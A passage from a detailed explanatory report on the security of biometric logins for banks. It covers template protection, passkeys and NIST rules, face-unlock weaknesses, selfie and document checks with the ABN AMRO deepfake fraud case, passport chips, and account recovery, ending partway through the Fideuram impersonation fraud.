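| Enrolled photo, other recogniser | 69% | 49% |
| Another photo, other recogniser | 55% | 34% |

The study makes two demanding assumptions about the attacker. The first is that he can submit any list of numbers as if it were an embedding, which means he controls the sensor or the software behind it. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method would work through a camera. The second is that he gets many tries, and the tests used more than 10,000 per person.

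*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) reduced the total to about 2,000 tries and extended the method to systems that use cosine similarity. Its tests used FMRs of 1% and 0.1%, and a stricter threshold would raise the total again. The first stage alone takes 1/FMR tries on average, or 10,000 tries at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. NIST allows 50 failures in a row, or 100 with liveness detection. At that FMR, an attacker would have about a 1% chance of completing even the first stage within 100 tries, compared with 63% at an FMR of 1%.

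A strict threshold and a limit on tries therefore protect the template as well as the login. The server has to enforce the limit, because an attacker who controls the sensor could bypass a limit set there. The server must also hide the similarity score. When a system revealed scores, the attack by Rahimi and colleagues needed only about 50 tries, so a limit of 50 to 100 failures might not stop it.

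This comparison applies to an attacker who starts with strangers' faces. An attacker who already has a good photograph of the customer doesn't need her template to copy her face.

### The copy that no template can refuse

Even a perfect protection scheme has to accept the real customer. Prabhakar and colleagues include this in their definition, under which a sample close enough to the enrolled one should succeed, regardless of where it came from. If a face swap made from holiday photographs produces an embedding as close to the template as the customer's own selfie does, the matcher will accept both.

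Suppose a bank uses a scheme that nobody can invert, and no one has ever broken into its database. A thief copies a customer's face from her public videos. The matcher rejects 2% of her own selfies, so it will reject roughly 2% of equally good copies. The bank notices the fraud, cancels her template and enrols her again. The new template looks nothing like the old one, but it has to match the same face, so the same copy still passes.

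If a bank's unprotected ArcFace templates were stolen, it might cancel them all and take new pictures. But in inversion tests on LFW, 95% of faces rebuilt from such templates matched another photo of the same person. If the bank also switched to ElasticFace, 94% would still match. Cancelling a template stops anyone from using the stolen record directly, but the thief can still use a face already reconstructed from it. Rahimi and colleagues describe biometric identifiers as irrevocable for this reason.

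If only the customer held the key, a thief would need it as well as a copy of her face. But the protection would then come from the key, which the bank could replace without any special template. If the bank instead stores the key and applies it for anyone who claims to be the customer, a copied face is enough to get in.

### What protection achieves after a leak

Template protection is still worthwhile, mainly because it makes a stolen database less useful. A thief with a million unprotected templates could automatically generate faces for nearly everyone in the database. If the templates resist inversion, he has to find a photograph of each customer separately. This greatly helps customers with no public pictures but does little for those who post videos every week.

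Template protection also helps keep other information private. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues note that researchers have extracted sex, race, age and hair colour from ordinary embeddings. A protected template should also make it harder to find the same person in two stolen databases. PolyProtect with selected keys scored between 0.19 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 means nobody can link two records of a person and 1 means anyone can. That is good but not perfect, and it applies only when the two records have different keys.

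Protecting templates matters more for traits that people rarely expose. A thief can usually find a face online, but a leaked record may be the only source for an iris or a finger vein pattern. The 2019 breach of millions of fingerprint and face records probably did more lasting harm by exposing the fingerprints, since many of the faces were already public. The inversion tests described here all used faces, so they don't show how well the same methods would protect less exposed traits.

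After a leak, a bank should treat unprotected templates like photographs of its customers. It should treat protected templates the same way if the keys were random or if its vendor can't say who has attacked the scheme. The bank should still cancel the leaked records, which makes them useless for direct injection. But it should also tell customers that someone may now have a usable copy of their face, and that a new template won't change this.

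## Using a biometric only to unlock a cryptographic key

A bank can't block a copied face by creating a new template, but it can avoid checking faces itself. In a passkey login, the customer's face or fingerprint unlocks a private cryptographic key on her own phone, computer or security key. The bank checks only that private key, so it needs no template. If a thief gets the private key, the customer can remove the passkey from her account and create another.

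### From a new key to a signature

The technical standard for passkeys is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), better known as WebAuthn, which all major browsers support. A customer registers once and then repeats steps 2 to 5 at every login:

1. Her phone creates two matching keys for the bank's website. It keeps the private key and sends the bank the public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them.
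2. When she logs in, the bank's server sends a *challenge*, a fresh random number. NIST requires at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values.
3. The phone asks for her face, fingerprint or PIN and compares it with its own record.
4. If the check succeeds, the phone signs the challenge with the private key. The signature also covers the website's address and a note that the phone has verified its user.
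5. The server checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

A toy version of RSA, one of the signature methods that passkeys can use, shows why a thief can't reuse an old signature. Suppose the public key is 3, the private key is 7, and both sides keep only remainders after dividing by 33. To sign the challenge 4, the phone computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The bank computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, so the signature is correct. At the next login the challenge is 5. A thief who recorded the old signature can send only 16, which gives 4 instead of 5. He needs the private key to compute the correct signature, 14. Anyone could find a private key of 7 by trying small numbers, but real keys are far too large for that.

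Now suppose that a thief has a perfect copy of the customer's face and voice, but doesn't have her phone:

| Step | What the copy gains him |
|---|---|
| Key creation | Nothing, because the phone doesn't derive the key from her face |
| Challenge | Nothing. Anyone can request a challenge, but he can't sign it |
| Local check | Nothing, because he has no camera to show the face to |
| Signature | Nothing, because the calculation uses only the key |
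| Website's address | Nothing. A cloned voice might talk her into visiting a false website, but her phone has no key for that address |

A copy of the owner's face becomes useful to an attacker if he steals her phone, since he can then show the copy to its camera. A copied face or voice may also help him if the account that syncs her keys accepts either one for recovery. A bank's account recovery has the same weakness if the bank accepts a face or voice as proof for registering a new key.

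The bank also may not know which person logged in. W3C notes that a verified login indicates the same user as before, but that this "user" may be several people if they all have access to the device.

### False websites and leftover passwords

The binding to the website's address protects customers from *phishing*, in which a false website tricks people into giving away their login details. One-time codes don't prevent this, because a customer can type her code into the false site and the thief can pass it on. With a passkey, her browser and phone check the address, so she doesn't have to notice that it's wrong.

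In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed the known attacks on passkeys and built two of their own. Every attack on the passkey itself required the attacker to compromise the victim's device or be physically close to it. They concluded that the claim that passkeys resist phishing largely holds. They assumed that the underlying cryptography was secure, so their review covers only attacks on other parts of the system.

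The easiest way to get around a passkey is to use another login method. Many websites still accept a password from customers who have a passkey, and Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate tricking someone into using the password instead as easy. Adding passkeys therefore does little for security if the bank still accepts an old password or voice login.

Websites also make mistakes in implementing the standard. *The State of Passkeys* tested 103 websites with 15 types of attack. Eighteen had critical flaws, which could let an attacker take over accounts, delete passkeys or lock users out, and 53 had at least one high-severity flaw. A bank should have its own website tested, because certified phones and security keys don't correct errors on its server.

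### NIST's rules and the reasons for them

NIST allows biometrics in federal logins only in a supporting role:

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| A biometric counts only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key | The false match rate ignores deliberate impersonation, and faces and fingerprints aren't secret |
| False match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group | A good average could hide a group whose members strangers can easily impersonate |
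| Comparison preferably on the device | A central system exposes more people to a single attack |
| A non-biometric alternative for everyone | Some people can't use the biometric, and it sometimes rejects those who can |
| A delay of at least 30 seconds between tries after five failures in a row, or ten with tested liveness detection | Repeated tries help an impostor, but liveness detection makes each one less likely to succeed |
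| No more biometric attempts after 50 failures in a row, or 100 with liveness detection | Delays alone only slow an impostor down |

NIST states most of these reasons. It doesn't give reasons for the demographic rule or the alternative, but they are fairly obvious. NIST also bans voice comparison.

The 30-second delay gives little protection by itself. Someone who waits the minimum time between attempts could get from the fifth failure to the fiftieth in under 23 minutes, and from the tenth to the hundredth in 45. The overall limit protects more, but only against impostors who need many tries.

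The limit on PINs is stricter. After ten wrong PINs in a row, the device has to disable the authenticator. NIST requires PINs to have at least four characters and recommends six. Phones usually accept the PIN whenever the face check fails, so an excellent face sensor adds little security if the PIN is easy to guess.

Two further rules apply when the phone is already unlocked. The customer has to present her face or PIN again to use the key, so a thief who snatches the phone can't simply open her account. The front camera may capture her face while she is reading the news, so the system must also require a deliberate action, such as tapping a button.

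If an agency compares faces on a central server, NIST requires it to authenticate the camera or device before taking the picture, and to protect the connection to the server. This would be hard for a website that accepts selfies from any webcam. On-device matching avoids the problem because the picture never has to leave the phone, although the phone's software still has to be trustworthy.

### Where to keep the key

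Sources use the word "passkey" differently. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), a census of the top 100,000 websites, reserves it for keys that a cloud service syncs between devices, while W3C's definition also includes keys that stay on one device. A vendor that advertises passkeys may mean either, and they fail in different ways:

| Type of key | After a loss | After a theft | Way back in |
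|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to one phone or computer | The key is gone | The thief needs the owner's face, finger or PIN | Another registered key, or account recovery |
| Synced | Her other devices still have the key | As above, but a thief may also attack the sync account remotely | Signing in to the sync service on a new device |
| On a security key | The key is gone | The thief needs a PIN or finger, if the website requires one | A spare that she registered beforehand |
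| On a smart card | The key is gone | The thief needs the card's PIN | A new card from the issuer |

Büttner and Gruschka (2025), in *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, rate device-bound keys as the safest, because secure hardware makes them nearly impossible to copy. A synced key has to leave the device, so the hardware can't isolate it, and malware may be able to steal it from the device's memory. Its security also depends on the company that syncs it. Google asks for a PIN or the screen lock of an existing Android device before it syncs keys to a new one. With some other providers, a single master password opens both the account and the stored keys. Büttner and Gruschka cite the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass as evidence that such companies get hacked.

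Some services also let customers share passkeys with other people or export them to a file. Sharing is effectively permanent, since the other person may copy the passkey before the owner withdraws access. The sync service no longer protects an exported file, so the owner should at least encrypt it with a password.

For these reasons, NIST excludes synced keys from the highest of its three assurance levels but permits them at the middle one. A website can make a similar distinction because a customer's device reports, when she registers a key, whether the key can ever leave the device. Under the W3C standard, this property can't change later. A bank could accept synced keys for everyday logins and ask for a device-bound key before allowing a change to the payment limit.

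I expect synced keys to be safer overall for most bank customers, despite their weaker protection against malware. People often lose their phones, and a customer whose only key was bound to the lost phone needs account recovery, which may be much easier to defeat by deception than a passkey. An employer that can replace keys in person has less reason to accept the weaker malware protection. Security keys cost from $30 to over $100 each, according to Büttner and Gruschka, and it is sensible to own two.

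The smart cards issued to US government employees tie each login to the specific encrypted connection as well as to the website's name. NIST considers this more secure than tying it to the name alone, because it works even against an impostor who has obtained a valid certificate for the real website. But ordinary customers rarely have a smart card or a reader.

A stolen key stops working as soon as the website removes the matching public key. But a customer who loses a phone holding keys for 40 websites may have to visit 40 accounts to get them all removed. *SoK* (2024), a survey of web authentication, finds that the passkey standards don't adequately address revocation on a large scale.

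### Phones that open for a photograph

Once a thief has the customer's phone, security depends heavily on the phone's local check, and many of these checks are weak. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports tests by Which?, the British consumer organisation. Since October 2022, its laboratories have tried to unlock 208 phones with a printed photo of the owner and succeeded with 133 (64%). The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

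The Dutch Consumers' Association found much the same. Of the 133 phones it had tested since June 2023 that were still on sale, 92 (69%) could be unlocked with a photo, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026). The share was 43% three years earlier. Expensive phones failed too, including a €1,300 Oppo and Samsung's €1,250 S25 Ultra, while every Apple and Google phone passed.

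Apple measures the depth of the face with thousands of invisible dots. Google's recent Pixel phones use an ordinary flat picture but analyse it well enough to pass the Which? test, so a phone doesn't need a depth sensor to reject a paper photo. Samsung's newer S26 range also passed the test.

These percentages are shares of the models tested, which the testers chose. iPhones pass and sell in large numbers, so the share of phones in use that a photo would unlock is probably lower. The tests also give each phone only a pass or a fail, not an error rate.

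Most of the phones that failed have face unlock that Android puts in Class 1, its category for biometric sensors meant for convenience. Speight explains that most British banking apps refuse Class 1 face unlock and ask for a fingerprint or PIN. So a photo will usually open the phone but not the bank's app. That is still serious, because the thief can read the owner's messages and email, where other services send password-reset links. Which? advises owners of these phones to turn face unlock off and use a fingerprint or a six-digit PIN.

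The bank can't tell from a passkey's signature which of these methods the customer used. Unless the bank also requires attestation of the device's security features, it relies on the phone's maker to prevent weak face unlock from giving access to the keys.

### Changing the record on a computer

Attackers can also change whose face a computer accepts, according to the German BSI's study of Windows Hello. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German firm ERNW demonstrated such an attack on Windows Hello for Business, the version for companies, as part of their work for the BSI. Someone with administrator rights on a computer could replace another user's stored face template and then log in to the company network as that user, according to *Windows Hello for Business* on ERNW's blog, Insinuator.

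Liveness detection doesn't stop this method because, as TechSpot points out, the camera captures a real, living person whose face matches the record. The method requires administrator rights, which is a serious obstacle, and someone who has them can already do a lot of damage on that computer. But the method also gives them a colleague's access to the rest of the network.

Microsoft's remedy is Enhanced Sign-in Security, which isolates the biometric data from the rest of Windows. According to Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access*, not all devices support it. A company that wants to use face login should check that computers support it before buying them, particularly if employees share machines.

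Lutra Security's *Windows Hello Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) lists another such flaw, which Microsoft disclosed a year later, in August 2026. Sensitive information was stored unencrypted, which allowed someone already authorised to use the computer to tamper with Windows Hello. The flaw scored 5.5 out of 10 for severity, and exploiting it required only basic user rights. Microsoft has released a fix, which customers have to install.

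On-device matching depends on how well the device protects the biometric records it stores. It still limits the damage from an attack, because altering one laptop doesn't help an attacker get into anyone else's phone.

### Malware

Malware on the device that holds the key is the most serious technical threat to passkeys. It may be able to copy a synced key. It can't copy a key out of secure hardware, but it may get the hardware to sign a login the owner didn't intend. NIST therefore requires the user to take a deliberate action for each login at its highest assurance level. A button on a separate security key is especially useful because software on the computer can't press it.

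Malware on the customer's computer can still wait for her to log in and then act in the open session, for example by changing payment details. Because passwords and face checks on a central server have the same problem, malware is a reason to protect devices and confirm payments separately rather than to prefer those methods to a passkey.

### Coercion and shared devices

A key offers little protection from someone who can force its owner to use it. *A Framework for Abusability Analysis*, by Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, examines this problem for people abused by a partner, relative or carer. The abuser often has access to the unlocked phone and knows the PIN or can demand it. The researchers tested seven kinds of abuse across 19 services and platforms, and most of them worked.

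In one attack, the abuser adds their own fingerprint or face to the victim's device. The devices did not clearly notify the victim, and the abuser could keep getting into her accounts even if she always logged out. In another, the abuser copies her passkeys to a different device. At CVS, Porkbun and TikTok, the researchers found no way for the victim to detect or end this access.

An abuser who learns a victim's password can register their own passkey on the account. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?* (Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, 2026), 31 people tried to secure a Google, PayPal or LinkedIn account after an intruder had done this. They had to remove the intruder's passkey, change the password and end the intruder's open sessions. Nobody managed all three without help. Some assumed that changing the password would cancel the passkey, and Google's security check-up, which didn't cover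 passkeys, led many to believe they had finished.

By the rule of three, a result of 0 out of 31 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. But every participant had a university degree and 14 had a technical one, so the general public would probably do no better. A key is easy to replace in principle, but the owner has to know that her account has one that shouldn't be there. Services could help by announcing every new passkey clearly and showing which device created it. Phone makers could do the same for every new face or fingerprint.

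Families who share a phone willingly have a milder version of this problem. Anyone who has enrolled a fingerprint or knows the PIN may be able to use every passkey on the phone, and the bank receives a valid signature whoever unlocks it. NIST tells public services to let several people register the same device, since many have no choice but to share, though it allows a cap on the number of accounts to prevent large-scale fraud. Family members who need to keep their accounts separate could each use a security key with its own PIN.

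### Customers without a suitable phone

A passkey doesn't require a smartphone or a biometric. Many laptops can hold one, a security key works on a borrowed computer, and a PIN can replace the face or fingerprint. The PIN satisfies NIST's requirement for a non-biometric alternative without adding a weaker login.

Cost is a real objection, but a bank can estimate it. If 5% of a million customers have no suitable device, giving each of them two $30 security keys would cost $3 million, before postage and support. That is a lot for a small bank, but it could issue keys first to the customers with the most to lose.

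This method is harder to use with people who bank only by telephone, because they can't send a cryptographic signature by speaking. If a caller has the bank's app, the bank can ask her to confirm the call there with her passkey, so a cloned voice won't work without her phone. If she has only a landline, the bank still needs another check, and it can require her to visit a branch for some changes.

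## Enrolling people and recovering accounts

A passkey protects a bank account only while the customer has it. Before she registers one, and after she loses her last one, the bank has no key to check and falls back on a face, a voice or a document. A fraudster without her passkey can try to open an account in her name, or call the bank pretending to be her and say she has lost her phone. If he succeeds, the bank registers a key that he holds, and his later logins pass its cryptographic check.

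On both occasions, many services compare a selfie with an identity document, a use that *DocFace+* (2018) already suggested for its matching method.

### Matching a selfie to a document

The 2025 US government rally that tested liveness detection also had two tracks for this check, one for each half. In the first, 16 systems compared selfies with the portraits on identity documents. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, 1,632 volunteers took part, using three models of phone.

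Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the minimum thresholds and five also met the stricter goals. Three systems rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. Some failed before comparing any faces because they couldn't properly crop the portrait out of the document. Paravision, among the best performers, had 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or about 1 in 300,000.

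Most of those comparisons paired people who looked nothing like each other. When the testers paired people with similar demographic characteristics, the median system's false match rate (FMR) was about 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level. Shufti, another vendor in the test, reports the same ratio, with 146 false matches in about 7.9 million ordinary comparisons (0.002%) and 50 in about 250,000 similar pairs (0.02%). Only Paravision stayed below 0.01% for similar pairs. Biometric Update's headline overstates these comparisons by calling them "targeted" spoof attacks, since the people in each pair only shared demographic characteristics and weren't deliberately imitating each other.

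The higher rate matters because a thief with many stolen documents can choose one whose owner resembles him. Suppose a system's FMR is 1 in 10,000 for random pairs and 11 in 10,000 for pairs of the same age, sex and ethnic group. A thief who tries 50 random documents has about a 0.5% chance that at least one matches his unaltered face. If all 50 come from people who share those traits with him, the chance is about 5%. A buyer should ask for the FMR on similar pairs, which is closer to the rate a fraudster would get.

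Errors can also differ between groups. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs tested its own service with 148 volunteers. The department's *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* gives a rejection rate of 0.7%, with no significant differences between groups, but false acceptances varied for Māori and Pasifika people. Monitoring only complaints from rejected customers would miss this, because a false acceptance harms someone who never applied.

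### Real documents and fake ones

Results were much worse on the document track, where seven systems had to tell genuine American identity documents from fakes supplied with help from a Homeland Security laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many fakes, four rejected too many genuine documents, and only one met the minimum standard on every measure.

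That one was evidently Microblink's, judging by the figures in Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 applications, of which 100 use a fake document:

| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Fakes that get through | Honest applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
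| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | 1 | 312 |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% | 14 | 59 |
| Unnamed system 4 | over 10% | over 97% | over 10 | over 9,600 |

Incode's system is the most convenient, but it accepts more than the 10% of fraudulent documents that NIST allows. The unnamed system accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents and more than 10% of fakes, so a forger had a better chance of passing than an honest applicant.

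Results may also differ by document type. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* says the test used more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. In either case, a European bank would need a separate test with the passports and cards its customers use.

AI adds to the difficulty because a fraudster can alter a picture of a document without making a physical forgery. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in detecting such alterations. The organizers tested entrants on familiar kinds of alteration and on kinds missing from the training data, and also on 20,000 images of real documents, some of them altered. Vendors of document checks, like vendors of deepfake detectors, should be able to report results for familiar and unfamiliar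 alterations separately.

### The ABN AMRO accounts

Even a perfect test of whether a document is genuine wouldn't detect that it belongs to somebody else. In a Dutch criminal case, a fraudster combined other people's documents with altered selfies.

The bank ABN AMRO asked new customers to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (Dutch News, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, a man from Amsterdam submitted doctored images of his own face with other people's documents. Some of the documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat and sent copies of their identity papers when asked. He denied knowing about the deepfakes and said somebody else had made them by controlling his computer remotely.

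The trial dealt with 46 accounts, though later reports give 47. In June 2026 the court sentenced the defendant to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, according to the news aggregator Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) adds that he must pay the bank more than €13,000. Police arrested a second suspect on 28 October in what appears to be the same case. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* says the bank, which it doesn't name, reported the fraud in May 2025.

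This fraud did beat the bank's biometric check, which was supposed to establish that the applicant's face matched the document but accepted dozens of selfies that only appeared to match. It is unclear whether the fraud also beat liveness detection. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an article by the security training company Brightside, points out that public reports don't establish how the pictures reached the bank. The man may have fed them into the app or found a way to upload them.

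The scheme also relied on deceiving people. The would-be tenants handed over their documents voluntarily, and criminals used some of the accounts for bank help-desk fraud, in which a caller poses as bank staff and persuades the victim to move money.

The bank discovered the fraud when one application combined a woman's document with a man's selfie. Brightside says a human reviewer noticed this. If so, the reviewer caught a mismatch that the matcher had missed, although no one looked until the fraud involved dozens of accounts.

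Another possible defence is to compare each new selfie with those of other recent applicants, since all of these pictures contained some of the same man's features. But comparing so many faces produces false alarms. If a bank compares each applicant with 100,000 others at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, it will find about ten false matches for every honest applicant. Even at Paravision's rate of 1 in 300,000, it would find about one for every three honest applicants. The search is practical only with a very strict threshold, which might miss blended faces, or within a much smaller group, such as applicants who used the same phone or address.

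In 2015, ABN AMRO's new smartphone sign-up required a one-cent payment as well as an identity document and a selfie, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. A payment from an account in the applicant's name shows that another bank has already checked someone's identity, but the requirement excludes people who have no account yet. Existing customers log in before the scan and selfie, according to ABN AMRO's *Providing your ID*, so a thief would also need the customer's login.

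Some customers object to these checks on privacy grounds. Kifid (2025), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, rejected one such complaint against ABN AMRO in January 2025. The customer argued that the bank had other ways to recognise him, but the panel found that the bank had a legitimate interest in asking for a scan and a selfie.

### Reading the chip in a passport

Reading the chip in each identity document might have prevented most of this fraud. Dutch passports and identity cards have chips, as do passports from most other countries, but the flat-hunters sent copies, which don't.

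An app that reads the chip goes through these steps:

1. The phone's camera reads the printed lines at the bottom of the photo page. They supply a code that opens the chip, so a stranger can't read a passport through its owner's pocket.
2. The chip sends the holder's details and portrait, together with a digital signature from the country that issued the passport.
3. The app checks the signature against that country's published certificate. If anyone has changed a letter of the name or a dot of the portrait, the check fails.
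4. The app sends the chip a challenge, which it answers with a private key that never leaves it. Someone who has copied all the data onto another chip can't do this. Some older passports lack such a key.
5. The app compares the applicant's selfie with the signed portrait.

The first four steps don't depend on whether the document looks right, so better image generators don't help a forger, who would need the issuing country's private key.

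The fifth step is as vulnerable to a copied face as before. A thief with a stolen passport has a genuine chip and needs only a convincing deepfake of the owner, so liveness and injection detection remain necessary. Because the signature stays valid after the owner reports the theft, the bank also needs access to a list of stolen passports. The chip does give the matcher a better picture. *Reducing Geographic Performance Differential for Face Recognition* (2020) explains that a portrait from the chip has no security patterns printed across the face and no glare from photographing the page.

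A signature proves which office issued a portrait, but the office may have signed the wrong portrait. If applicants can bring their own photographs, someone could submit one that blends two people's faces, and both people might then pass as the holder. Taking the photograph at the counter prevents this.

Reading a chip usually requires an app and a phone with a short-range radio, so it doesn't suit banks that enrol people through a website. American driving licences generally have no such chip.

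### Mobile driving licences and the European wallet

A signed digital ID keeps the issuer's signature but replaces the booklet with a record on a phone. Some US states, for example, issue mobile driving licences.

The issuer computes a separate hash for each field of the licence, such as the name, date of birth or portrait, and signs the list of hashes. If it signed the licence as a single block, the customer would have to reveal all of it to use any part of it. When a shop asks whether she is over 18, her phone sends only that field and the signed list, so the shop learns nothing else about her. The shop's software hashes the field, finds the result in the list and checks the signature.

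Hashes alone wouldn't hide the other fields. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so the shop could hash them all and see which one matched a hash in the list. The issuer therefore adds a long random number to each field before hashing it, and the phone reveals that number only when it reveals the field.

Another key ties the licence to its holder. When the issuer puts the licence on the holder's phone, it includes the phone's public key in the signed record. The phone later signs a challenge with the matching private key, much as it does with a passkey. A thief who copies the licence but not the private key can't use it. The phone's face, fingerprint or PIN check ties the phone to the holder, and a bank that needs more proof can compare a selfie with the signed portrait.

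This arrangement moves the problem of enrolment to the issuer. If a state puts a licence on the wrong person's phone because a deepfake passed its check, every bank that relies on the signature will accept the impostor. However, a state can do this check better than a bank. It already has a portrait, often taken at its own counter, so the applicant doesn't supply both of the faces being compared. It also needs to run the check only once per licence, and can revoke the licence if it finds a mistake.

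EU law gives every member state until late December 2026 to offer its residents a digital identity wallet. Banks have about another year before they must accept it from customers who choose to use it. As of early December 2026, a bank couldn't yet count on its customers having a wallet. The technical standards are further along. According to *2025*, an annual review by the OpenID Foundation, which writes such standards, the foundation's specifications moved from pilots into national infrastructure during 2025.

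### Appearing in person

An applicant at a counter can't feed a false picture into the app or use a face swap, which only works on a screen. Staff can feel the document, read its chip and look at the person holding it. Opening 47 accounts in person would have required up to 47 visits, each with a risk of arrest.

Staff make mistakes when they compare strangers' faces, and a fraudster may find a look-alike or bribe somebody. In-person visits also cost money and exclude people who live far away or can't travel. They are therefore most useful for risky cases and for people remote methods can't serve.

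| Method | Evidence that the ID is genuine | What ties it to the applicant | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed document | Its appearance | A selfie compared with the printed portrait | People whose documents the software misjudges |
| Passport chip | The issuer's signature and, usually, the chip's own key | A selfie compared with the signed portrait | People without a chipped document or suitable phone |
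| Signed digital ID | The issuer's signature | A key on the phone and the phone's local check | People without a suitable phone |
| In person | Inspection, preferably with a chip reading | Staff who compare the face | People who can't reach an office |

A bank can offer several of these methods without letting fraudsters choose the weakest. For example, it could open a full account for someone who has an ID with a chip or a signed ID. Someone who has only photographed a document could get a limited account until she visits a branch.

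### Personhood credentials and iris scans

Some services don't need to identify their users. The operator of a discussion forum or a free trial may only want to stop one person, or one person's software, from opening a thousand accounts. A *personhood credential* is a digital credential showing that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer, without revealing the holder's name.

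In a typical design, the holder's phone stores a secret number that the issuer has approved. When she joins a forum, the phone combines this secret with the forum's name to compute a pseudonym, and proves cryptographically that the issuer approved the secret without revealing it. If she tries to join the same forum again, the phone computes the same pseudonym and the forum rejects her. A different forum sees a different pseudonym, so the two forums can't tell that they share a member.

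The difficult part is preventing people from enrolling twice. An issuer without identity documents has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, and each comparison adds to the chance of a false match. With 10 million people enrolled and a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million, each newcomer would match ten strangers on average, and the issuer would turn away nearly all honest people. To wrongly refuse fewer than 1% of them, the issuer needs an FMR of about 1 in a billion.

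Faces don't vary enough for this. Irises come much closer, which is why World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's eyes with a purpose-built device called the Orb. The operator also controls the camera, which makes it harder to inject fake images.

Privacy regulators have objected to iris enrolment. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024 after complaints, including some about the scanning of minors. Two months later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found World's collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive for its purpose. A leak of iris data would also do more lasting damage than a leak of selfies. World says it doesn't keep the images by default, but some record has to remain to compare newcomers against, and people can't verify what a scanner has deleted.

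Eye disease or injury also prevents some people from enrolling, and others live far from any scanner. If many services came to require the credential, an issuer that wrongly refused someone would shut that person out of all of them. A government could issue credentials from its population register instead of scanning eyes, but this would exclude people without papers and give the government control over who may take part.

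Even a fair and private scheme can't stop people from selling or lending their credentials. It also doesn't replace a bank's identity check, because it deliberately hides the customer's identity, which the bank has to establish.

### Getting back in after losing a key

A customer who loses her only key has to prove her identity again to recover her account, and an impostor can ask for the same recovery. The most effective measure is to make recovery requests rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers, and each key has a 5% chance of being lost in a year. With one key each, 50,000 customers a year need recovery. With two keys each and independent losses, only about 2,500 lose both, and the bank may be able to see that many people in person. Losses aren't fully independent, because a burglar can take a phone and a laptop that each hold a key, so it's safer to keep the second key somewhere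 else.

| Way back in | What a thief needs | When it lets the owner down |
|---|---|---|
| A second registered key | That key and its PIN or the owner's finger | She never registered one, or lost both together |
| A recovery code | The code | She lost the paper |
| Approval from a trusted device | The unlocked device, or an owner who approves by mistake | She has only one device |
| A call-back | Her phone number | Her number has changed |
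| A help desk | A persuasive story | Staff don't believe her |

A *recovery code* is a long random number that the bank gives the customer to keep on paper. The bank needs to store only a hash of it. A ten-digit code has ten billion possible values, so a thief with ten guesses has a one in a billion chance of getting it right, and cloning the customer's voice or face doesn't improve those odds. But a thief can still trick the customer into revealing the code through phishing, as with a password. The bank should accept the code only once and warn the customer when somebody uses it.

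Approval from a trusted device works much like a second key, except that the owner presses a button on her old laptop to admit her new phone. A fraudster can exploit this by starting the process himself, then calling her, posing as the bank, and telling her to press "yes". The laptop should therefore show clearly that someone is adding a new phone and where that phone is.

A waiting period can strengthen any of these methods. The bank warns the customer at every address and device it has on record, then waits before it registers the new key. If she has a 60% chance of noticing the warning each day, a three-day wait gives her a 94% chance of seeing it in time (1 − 0.4³), assuming the days are independent. An honest customer also has to wait three days, which is hard if she needs to pay rent. The bank can reduce the harm by letting her receive money and make small payments to people she has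 paid before. A waiting period doesn't help if the thief controls all the addresses, or if an abusive partner reads the warnings first.

### Call-backs, help desks and the Fideuram fraud

In a call-back, the bank rings the number it already has for the customer instead of trusting an incoming call. This defeats a cloned voice if the real customer answers. In a 2023 Dutch case, a man allegedly took over customers' phone numbers and answered as the customer when one bank called to activate a new card. A second bank relied on security questions, which he allegedly answered correctly, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam man allegedly stole €2 million in elaborate debit card fraud* (2023). A bank should therefore refuse to use a number that changed recently and avoid relying on a call-back alone.

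Even so, a call-back might have prevented a much larger loss. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows the account in the newspaper Corriere della Sera, reports that the message asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from acting itself. Molesini then got a call from a man who sounded like someone he knew personally, the head of a law firm's Italian office. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and Molesini asked the finance director to send the money.

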